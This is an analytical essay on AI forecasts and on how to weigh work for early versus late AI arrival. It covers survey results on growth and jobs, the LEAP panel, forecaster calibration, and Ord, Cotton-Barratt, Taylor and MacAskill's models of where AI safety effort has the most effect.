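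The person in the earlier example, whose leverage is four times as large if change is rapid, has a break-even probability of 20%. All four averages are below that, which seems to favour working on the gradual scenario, but they concern what AI will be able to do. In the person's rapid scenario, the world itself changes within a few years, and the respondents gave separate forecasts that bear on that.

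### Growth and jobs

The researchers asked for economic forecasts that took everything into account, and for forecasts that assumed each level of AI progress. Overall, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, compared with 2.4% over the previous five years. If AI progress is rapid, the forecast rises to 3.3%.

For employment, the main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects 61% in 2030, or about 59% if progress is rapid. The differences grow by mid-century:

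| Median forecast | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58% | 55% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 58% |

Some of the fall in participation would happen anyway as the population ages. To isolate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2050 forecasts for rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The gap of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 10 million jobs. Economists expect unemployment to reach only 6% even if progress is rapid, so most of the people without those jobs would have stopped looking for work.

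Growth and participation rates like these have precedents. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, before many women had joined the workforce. None of the groups' median forecasts comes near the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

The medians hide a lot of uncertainty, however. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7%.

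### Why economists expect so little extra growth

It may seem inconsistent to give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and then forecast nearly normal growth. But the economists' numbers fit together. Their median growth forecasts for the years to 2029 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate and 3.3% with rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%.

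Even if the economists raised the probability of rapid progress to 50% and reduced the probabilities of slow and moderate progress in proportion, their overall growth forecast would be only 2.8%. The forecast is low because they expect even very capable AI to add little to growth at first.

The most common reason they gave was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because businesses had to reorganise around them. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists other reasons, including shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and tasks that still need people, which limit how much the rest of the work can speed up.

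The speed of adoption greatly affects yearly growth. On the economists' forecasts, rapid AI progress would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. Spread over 25 years, that gain adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth each year. If businesses absorbed it in five years, it would add about 4.6 points a year.

In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), one of the superforecasters in the survey thinks the other respondents are far too cautious and predicts US growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The forecaster argues that past technologies spread slowly because existing companies, run by people, had to adopt them, whereas AI able to do nearly any job could staff new companies that would drive the old ones out of business, with little need to hire or retrain anybody. The post also suggests that many respondents imagined AI improving quickly until 2030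 and then stopping.

The survey's design makes that mistake possible. The scenarios specify only what AI can do in 2030, so a forecast for 2050 depends on what each respondent assumed about the twenty years in between. The researchers also showed historical data next to the questions, which they acknowledge may have drawn the answers toward the past. Few of the people who work most closely with AI took part. According to *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, only 30 of the roughly 2,200 people in the AI industry whom the researchers listed completed the survey. If those with the most dramatic expectations were too busy to spend eight hours on it, the AI experts' average is too low.

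So far, the economy has behaved more as the economists expected. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. The investment boom is among the largest in peacetime American history, but most of the money is spent on imports, which do not add to US output. Both effects come from preparing to use AI and from expectations about it, whereas the economists and the dissenting superforecaster disagree about the gains from using it. Furman finds the signs of higher productivity from its use "debatable and not large".

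This supports the economists' view of the first few years, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2040s. The superforecaster also did not expect obvious effects on the whole economy until about 2030.

### What the experts disagree about

People might disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable it will become, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's 2025 argument that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". To test this, they measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of the forecasts.

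They began by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts for growth, and then pooled the distributions. The variance of the pool, a standard measure of spread, divides into two parts. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. The researchers treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario here, and divided each term again into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. For growth up to 2030, the shares are:

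| Source of spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore contributes about fifty times as much as disagreement about its progress. This is because the economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, that difference alone separates their growth forecasts by only 0.13 points (0.13 × 1). Their forecasts for growth assuming rapid progress vary much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%.

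But this calculation only shows that the pace of AI progress matters little to people who think AI will have little effect on growth. For someone who expects 30% growth after rapid progress, the same 13-point difference in probability would move the forecast by more than three and a half points. In the researchers' worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and about 2% without it, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. So Cunningham could be right about the public argument between AI company leaders and sceptical economists, even though he is wrong about the economists in this survey.

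### A third scenario

If the economists are right, AI could surpass people at most work by 2030 and the economy could still take decades to change. Because neither the rapid nor the gradual scenario describes that world well, someone choosing between them may need a third, in which AI capabilities advance rapidly but the economy changes gradually.

The third scenario's effect on a decision depends on whether the person's work concerns what AI can do or how much the economy has changed. In the original example, rapid change had a probability of 0.25 and a leverage of 4, while gradual change had a leverage of 1. Suppose that 0.25 is only the chance of rapid progress in capability, and that the person thinks such progress would have a one-in-five chance of transforming the economy and institutions within a few years. The probabilities are then 0.05 for the rapid scenario, 0.20 for the third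 and 0.75 for the gradual one.

For someone working to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, the danger comes from AI capability. Their work might therefore keep its leverage of 4 in the third scenario, giving it a total weight of 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, against 0.75 for work aimed at the gradual scenario. Sudden mass unemployment would also require rapid economic change, so someone preparing for it should group the third scenario with the gradual one. The weights are then 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for work aimed at rapid change and 0.95 for work aimed at gradual change. With the same forecast, the first person should focus on rapid progress and the second on gradual change.

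The survey's 14% is therefore the wrong number for decisions that depend on the economy. Someone who counted only growth above 7% a year as civilisation-scale change would multiply 14% by the one-in-ten chance that the typical economist gave to such growth, and get 1.4%.

If the threshold is instead a doubling of the rate of technological progress, what economists expect from rapid AI progress is already transformative. Economists usually measure that rate by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain. It has recently grown by about 1% a year, and the median economist expects 2% a year in the years to 2029 if AI progress is rapid. However, the United States saw similar productivity growth after the Second World War and remained recognisable.

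### Probability, vote share and best match

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will question more than 300 experts regularly for three years. Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The scenarios were the same as in the economic survey, but the panel had answered a different question: what percentage of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI?

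Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. A respondent who thinks the probability of an eruption is 51% should answer close to 100%, because the volcanologists will know by then whether it erupted and nearly all of them will agree.

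The wording can change a decision. Imagine a respondent who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, the respondent expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. The same belief could produce any of these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 20% |
| What share of the panel will choose it, on average over the possibilities? | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% |
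| What share of the panel will most probably choose it? | 10% |

Suppose the break-even probability is 20%. Someone who mistook the second answer for a probability would work on the rapid scenario, and someone who made the same mistake with the third answer would work on the gradual scenario. Someone who used the true belief would find the two options equally good.

One of the report's authors replied that nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid", so the researchers asked people to predict a panel's judgement, which lets them score and reward the predictions later. The institute nevertheless corrected the report in late 2025, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

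The economic survey used better wording. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel in 2030. The answers are real probabilities, but they concern the panel's verdict, which could be wrong. If respondents allowed for a 10% chance of error in either direction, an answer of 14% would mean they thought the scenario itself had only a (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8 = 5% chance. Many respondents probably ignored the possibility of panel error and gave their own view of AI progress, in which case their answers would need no correction.

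Both surveys also asked which scenario would match best, so a world can count as "rapid" without meeting the full description, as long as the moderate scenario fits less well. Someone whose plans depend on the full description should use a lower probability for the rapid scenario. Someone who cares only about mental work might need a higher one, since AI could surpass researchers and programmers while robots still do plumbing poorly.

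Bouchard mainly objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option may have pulled the answers upward. The report's author replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Wording can have such effects. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events as a guide.

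LEAP repeated the economic survey's scenario question in February 2026, and its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the original study. The two surveys asked different economists, so the rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind, though the later date could explain part of it. For the person with a break-even probability of 20%, the original median clearly favours gradual-scenario work and the later one makes the options equal. Assuming rapid progress, economists in the two surveys forecast almost the same growth, 3.3% and 3.0% a year to 2029.

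### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Most of these forecasts will not resolve for years, but one has resolved early. In 2025 LEAP asked experts whether AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

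On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge guided the search himself but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude's contribution seems to meet the standard of substantial assistance. The question may already have been settled in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

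This one result cannot show whether the experts were well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events they consider 60% likely actually happen. A single success is consistent with good calibration, but a single failure would be too.

The date of the solution is more informative than the fact that one was found. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, the median expert's 60% over fifteen years would mean about 6% a year, and about 7% in the first fifteen months, so that expert should be fairly surprised by the date. On the same assumption, an expert who gave 81% would have given a solution that early a chance of about 13%, and one who gave 30% a chance of about 3%. Someone who had trusted those two experts equally should now put about 80% of their trust in the more optimistic one, at least on AI and mathematics.

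Experts also underestimated AI progress in a second LEAP forecast. Only 23% predicted that AI would master the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030, and models did so in 2026. But both results come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they probably share a cause and amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Early results can also mislead, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until 2040. If forecasters gave a perfectly calibrated 60% to each of a hundred unrelated questions of this kind, about seven would have resolved after fifteen months, all of them "yes". Anyone who looked only at those seven would think the forecasts were far too low. A fair test has to include the questions that are still open.

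The proof is stronger evidence about the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and in mathematics this is already out of date. It is reasonable to give rapid capability a higher probability than the economists did before the proof. But if their view of AI's economic effects is correct, even doubling the probability from 14% to 28% would raise expected growth by only about 0.14 percentage points. A proof in pure mathematics is almost no evidence of how quickly hospitals, builders and government offices will change the way they work.

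### Good forecasts over months and over decades

The superforecasters in the economic survey gave rapid progress the lowest probability of any group. Their excellent forecasting records are one reason to trust them when forecasts conflict, but they earned those records mostly on questions about world events that resolved within months.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by about 20 points in spring 2025.

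Forecasting accurately over a few months depends largely on following the news and knowing how often similar things have happened before. Most institutions and trends last that long, so "no change" is often a good prediction. A forecast for 2050 depends on whether those trends will break, and there are no similar cases to count for the effects of AI that surpasses people at most work. The habits that make someone accurate over three months could even make their 2050 forecasts worse, if those habits lead them to rely too heavily on the past.

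Long-range forecasts also produce too few results to learn from. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, it takes about 24 independent questions to clearly distinguish the error from bad luck. Short-range questions can provide that many results in a few months, but questions about the next fifteen years take fifteen years to resolve fully. Asking many long-range questions at once helps less than it seems to, because forecasts of growth, employment and scientific discovery in 2040 all depend on how AI develops and are likely to be wrong together.

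A good short-term forecasting record suggests that a person can handle probabilities and does not exaggerate, which is a reason to listen to their arguments about 2050. But it isn't strong enough evidence to settle a disagreement between 2.5% and 32% growth, especially when one of the superforecasters holds the higher view.

Some short-term questions bear directly on the disagreement. Karger and colleagues also asked how much US output per hour of work would grow between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and that figure is due in early 2027. A large rise would be more direct evidence against the economists' expectation of slow adoption than another mathematical proof, although one year's productivity is a noisy measure. If there is no rise, both sides can say they didn't expect one so soon.

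## The 2015 model of work for early and late AI

A scenario's weight depends on its probability, which comes from forecasts, and on leverage. In 2014 and 2015, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to work out how the value of AI safety research, which aims to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe, depends on when AI arrives. Their estimates are more than ten years old, but anyone can put new ones into the same formulas.

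### Growth first, research later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked which kinds of work people should do first if they have decades to try to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster.

The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant dangers less clearly than close ones. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was greater, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. If they had waited, they would have known better what to work on.

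Ord set four considerations against this. The first is course setting, which means finding out which direction the whole effort should take. A correction does more good the earlier it comes. The second is self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. The third is growth, which turns labour now into more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, but Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the easily persuaded had all joined. The fourth is serial depth: some research has stages that must be done in order, just as builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next. Ord was least certain about this one, because examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

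Nearsightedness most reduces the value of research on a specific danger. It affects money, political influence and supporters much less, because people can redirect these once they understand the problem. Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most specific research for later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting was ten times as valuable early on. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real, win academic respect or give a new movement something concrete to gather around.

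This advice assumed that AI was a long way off. Ord relied on a survey from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median expert gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. Ord concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. A year later, Cotton-Barratt stopped assuming a single date and asked what people should do if AI might come much sooner.

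### The value of one more year of work

Cotton-Barratt calls AI early if a roughly human-level system arrives within 20 years, and late if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He leaves out longer waits because present work probably matters less for them. This definition of "early" is much broader than the rapid scenario, since it includes an arrival in year 19.

Comparing the two periods requires a rule for how the value of extra work falls as the total grows. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt derived one for problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economically viable fusion reactor. Suppose people solve a problem completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, and get nothing before that. If they don't know the threshold even to the nearest power of ten, it is about as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and 10,000.

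Let a be the lowest plausible threshold and b the highest, with equal probability for each equal step on a logarithmic scale between them. The chance that a total effort of x is enough is the share of that scale which x covers:

P(success) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

The derivative gives the value of one more unit of effort:

dP/dx = 1 / (x × ln(b/a)).

If the threshold lies between 100 and 100,000 person-years, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The value of extra work is therefore inversely proportional to the total effort. One more person-year adds about 0.0145 points when the total is 1,000 person-years, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000.

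Here x is the total effort by the deadline, including what other people will do later. If a researcher takes an easy step today, someone else who would have taken it later can move on to a harder one. The researcher's real contribution is therefore one more step at the end.

The other factor, ln(b/a), measures how wide the uncertainty is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the wider the uncertainty, the less likely any given effort is to turn failure into success. But ln(b/a) matters little when comparing early with late AI. If the difficulty of one problem spanned six powers of ten and the other three, including ln(b/a) would change the comparison by only a factor of two, so Cotton-Barratt left it out.

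There is some evidence that whole fields of research have logarithmic returns too. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because each doubling of resources adds the same amount. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. But Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, found the logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In new fields, which would have included AI safety in 2015, the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total.

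### If other people's effort stays the same

Cotton-Barratt's direct model assumes that one person's work does not change how much anyone else does. The value of extra work on early AI, divided by the value of extra work on late AI, is then the product of three ratios:

[p(early)/p(late)] × [n(early)/n(late)] × [r(late)/r(early)].

p is the probability of each period, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. The relevance, n, accounts for nearsightedness by measuring how useful today's work will be compared with work done just before AI arrives. The effort ratio is inverted because extra work is worth 1/r.

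Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for their estimates. Eight people estimated one probability ratio after discussing it, and he collected five estimates of each of the other ratios without discussion.

| Ratio | Individual estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | From 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
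| Total effort by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The direct model uses the first three rows:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, although late AI was between four and five times as likely. Almost all of this advantage comes from neglectedness, the third ratio. If both problems were going to receive the same total effort, extra work on early AI would be worth 0.33 times as much as extra work on late AI, and the advice would be to work on late AI instead.

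### If work attracts more work

A useful piece of research can also bring people into a field, and they in turn bring in others. Cotton-Barratt's growth model takes this to the extreme. It assumes that the total work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, so that anyone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it is large or small. The deadline and the final total then drop out, and the comparison depends only on probability and on h, the effort each problem has received so far:

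[p(early)/p(late)] × [h(late)/h(early)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, late AI is the better choice by about half.

Some invented totals with the same ratios show how the two models differ. Suppose people have so far put 100 person-years into early AI and 300 into late AI, and that by the deadline the totals will be 1,000 and 10,000. In the growth model, one extra person-year today raises the early total by 1%, or 10 person-years, and the late total by a third of 1%, or 33 person-years. Each person-year in the late total is still worth only a tenth as much. But a contribution to late AI now ends up more than three times as large because it has decades to multiply. This makes up for most of the tenfold disadvantage in neglectedness, and the greater probability of late AI makes up for the remainder.

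Cotton-Barratt considered both sets of assumptions unrealistic and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. It would be a mistake to average 3.3 and 0.66 and conclude that early AI wins by two to one. He warns in a footnote that the quantity to compare is the ratio of expected values, which is different from the expected value of the ratio. With the invented totals, and leaving out the constant for difficulty, the values before multiplying by probability are:

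| | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015 | 1/10,000 = 0.0001 |
| Growth model | 1/100 = 0.01 | 1/300 = 0.0033 |
| Average of the two | 0.0058 | 0.0017 |

Multiplying the ratio of the averages by 0.22 gives about 0.74, which favours late AI. The growth model dominates the average because work is worth far more if it attracts other people. On these numbers, late AI is the better choice for anyone who gives the growth model more than about a 17% chance of being right.

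That threshold would be higher if growth stopped early. Ord expected any movement to level off once it had reached the people most likely to join. A recruit who would have joined a few years later anyway then adds little to the final total. Other people may even do less in response. Cotton-Barratt noted in December 2014 that funders might leave a problem after someone else had taken its best opportunities, and thought this more likely in the long term than the short term. If that is right, the effect would most reduce the value of work on late AI.

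### How much the estimates matter

Multiplying the lowest estimates of each factor in the direct model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which favours late AI by more than eight to one. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or about 150, which favours early AI. These extremes probably exaggerate the disagreement, since one person would have to hold the most extreme view on every question to reach either result. With the probability ratio fixed at 0.22, 19 of the 25 possible pairings of relevance and neglectedness estimates favour early AI.

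Changing one estimate at a time, with the others at their medians, shows which of them can reverse the answer:

| Estimate changed | Result at its lowest | Result at its highest | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct model (3.3 at the medians)** | | | |
| Probability | 2.6 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Relevance | 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.45 |
| Neglectedness | 0.46 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| **Growth model (0.66 at the medians)** | | | |
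| Probability | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.33 |
| Effort so far | 0.22 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Only the lowest estimate of neglectedness reverses the direct model's conclusion. The growth model's conclusion is easier to reverse, because two of the five people thought late AI had already received at least 6.5 times as much work as early AI.

If AI is certain to arrive in one period or the other, the break-even probability ratios of 0.07 and 0.33 correspond to a 6% and a 25% chance of early AI. Both models favour late AI below 6% and early AI above 25%. The median colleague's ratio of 0.22 corresponds to 18%, so in 2015 the choice of model determined whether to favour early or late AI.

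The assumption of logarithmic returns affects the result as much as the estimates do, and Cotton-Barratt says in his appendix that a different rate could change his conclusions substantially. If returns followed the square root of effort, as in Wagner-Döbler's new fields, the value of extra work would be proportional to 1/√x. A tenfold difference in total effort would then change that value by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and the direct model would give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1. Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes searches in which the promise of different lines of inquiry varies over many powers of ten, so that total progress approaches a ceiling. If the distance to that ceiling shrank in proportion to 1/x, the value of extra work would be proportional to 1/x², and the direct model would favour early AI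 by 33 to 1.

Uncertainty about future effort makes work on late AI more valuable than the average effort suggests. Suppose early AI will receive 1,000 person-years of work, and late AI either 5,000 or 50,000 with even odds. The average for late AI is 27,500, which suggests a neglectedness ratio of 27.5. But the value of extra work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort, and the average of 1/5,000 and 1/50,000 is about 1/9,100, so the correct ratio is only 9.1. Most of the expected value of work on late AI comes from the case where it receives only 5,000 person-years.

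Cotton-Barratt thought that neither work on early AI nor work on late AI was better than the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He took the results as weak support for shifting some effort towards early AI. The results also suggested that people working on late AI should put much of their effort into attracting others, which agrees with Ord's advice.

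### The models with inputs from 2026

The probability of early AI has risen a great deal since 2015. Ord's forecast for transformative AI now has a median of 2038, with a one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than 100 years. More than half of the probability therefore falls within the next 20 years and less than 40% in the 50 years after that, which makes the first period at least 1.25 times as likely as the second.

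AI researchers were somewhat more cautious when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A straight line between those dates gives early AI about 42%, and a ratio of at least 0.7. A ratio of 1 is then a reasonable round number:

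direct model: 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15

growth model: 1 × 3 = 3.

Both models now favour early AI, and the disagreement of 2015 disappears.

However, the researchers' answers depended heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% only by 2116. Those dates imply a probability ratio of about 0.5, which lowers the growth model's result to 1.5. The later dates deserve less trust now than they did in 2023. The same researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years, but Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after only three.

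The models disagree again if only the next five years count as early. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and about a 70% chance of arriving between then and a hundred years from now, so the ratio of early to late probability is 0.29. With the other estimates unchanged, the direct model gives 4.3 and the growth model 0.86. Someone choosing between the next five years and everything later is in much the same position as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were in 2015. But the other estimates would change too, because other people would have less time to contribute, which makes the early problem more neglected.

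The figure for past effort is probably the most out of date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid working on early AI, because twenty years of such work would look silly if AI had not arrived by then. More than a thousand people now work for AI safety organisations, many of them on current kinds of language models, and this work is likely to be most useful if AI comes soon. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that specialists already hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. If early AI has received twice as much work as late AI, the ratio of past effort is 0.5 instead of 3. The growth model then gives 0.5 and favours work on late AI, even if early and late AI are equally likely.

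Relevance has probably moved the other way. In 2015, researchers had to guess what kind of system they were trying to make safe. Researchers can now experiment on models that may closely resemble the first transformative AI if it arrives soon. If it arrives late, they still have to guess what it will be like. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Doubling the relevance ratio to 3 would raise the direct model's result from 15 to 30.

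Cotton-Barratt's colleagues were also estimating human effort, whereas AI may do much of the remaining safety research itself. Ord considered this in a 2026 online discussion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do over a hundred times as much work on a topic as people can now, in time to be useful. Otherwise, it will do no significant extra work. Under logarithmic returns, a person's work on the topic keeps its full value in half the cases and less than a hundredth of it in the rest, so its expected value roughly halves. At a 90% chance, it falls to about a tenth of its full value. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident, because outsiders may lack access to the best systems and AI may become good at engineering well before philosophy.

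If AI is equally likely to help in time in both periods, the effect cancels out. If the chance is 50% for early AI and 90% for late AI, the direct model's advantage for early AI becomes nearly five times larger. A fast transition might leave less time for such help, but it could also arrive just before the deadline in either case.

A nearer deadline also weakens Ord's original argument for putting growth first. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 240 times larger in 30 years, but only nine times larger in the 12 years to his current median date. Ord now gives more weight to neglectedness. In his Forethought essay, he expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which makes direct work on them more valuable now than later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slower project will finish too late.

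## The 2026 estimate of where effort has most effect

Cotton-Barratt's models treat success as equally valuable whether AI arrives early or late. But avoiding a catastrophe is worth more if the world does well afterwards, and how well it does may depend on when AI arrives. In January 2026 the researcher Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill added this factor in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note for the research organisation Forethought.

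### Automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill ask what would happen if AI fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Automation could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster.

If an intelligence explosion happens by 2027, one of today's leading American AI companies will very likely be responsible. Better software would drive most of it, so AI abilities would rise quickly. Governments and most industries would have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement would exist. One company or country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival.

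By 2035 the United States would probably still lead, but China would have a substantial chance of leading, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. By 2045 the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Society would have had a decade or two to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.

Taylor and MacAskill also expect a later explosion to be slower. If AI is hard to improve, automation comes later and the explosion that follows is slower. AI will probably automate software research before chip production, so an explosion that starts late is more likely to depend on building chips and factories. A slower explosion gives institutions more warning and more time to use human-level AI workers under human control.

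### Two ways to improve the future

Let S be the chance of avoiding AI takeover and V the value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where a nearly ideal future is worth 1. If a future after takeover is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is S × V. A person can raise either factor:

takeover impact = (increase in S) × V

trajectory impact = (increase in V) × S.

Research on controlling AI systems mainly raises S. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, or improving the quality of public debate, mainly raises V. Some work raises both, but Taylor and MacAskill treat them separately for simplicity.

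The formulas correspond to a rectangle with width S and height V. Work to reduce takeover risk widens the rectangle by adding a strip of height V, so a cut of one percentage point in that risk adds twice as much value in a scenario where V is 0.2 as in one where V is 0.1. Most earlier arguments about leverage compared only the size of the cut.

### The two sets of estimates

To estimate V for each date, Taylor and MacAskill list what could spoil the future even without AI takeover. Fewer than 20 people might end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. A war or an engineered pandemic might kill billions. The people in power might hold values that wouldn't become good ones after careful reflection. People with good enough values might commit too early, fall for persuasive but false ideas, or fail to reach agreements with people who want something else.

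Each percentage below is the chance of avoiding one of these failures, given that people have avoided takeover and all the failures in the rows above it.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
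| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **V, multiplied out** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.0436** | **0.0681** | **0.0420** |
| V, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

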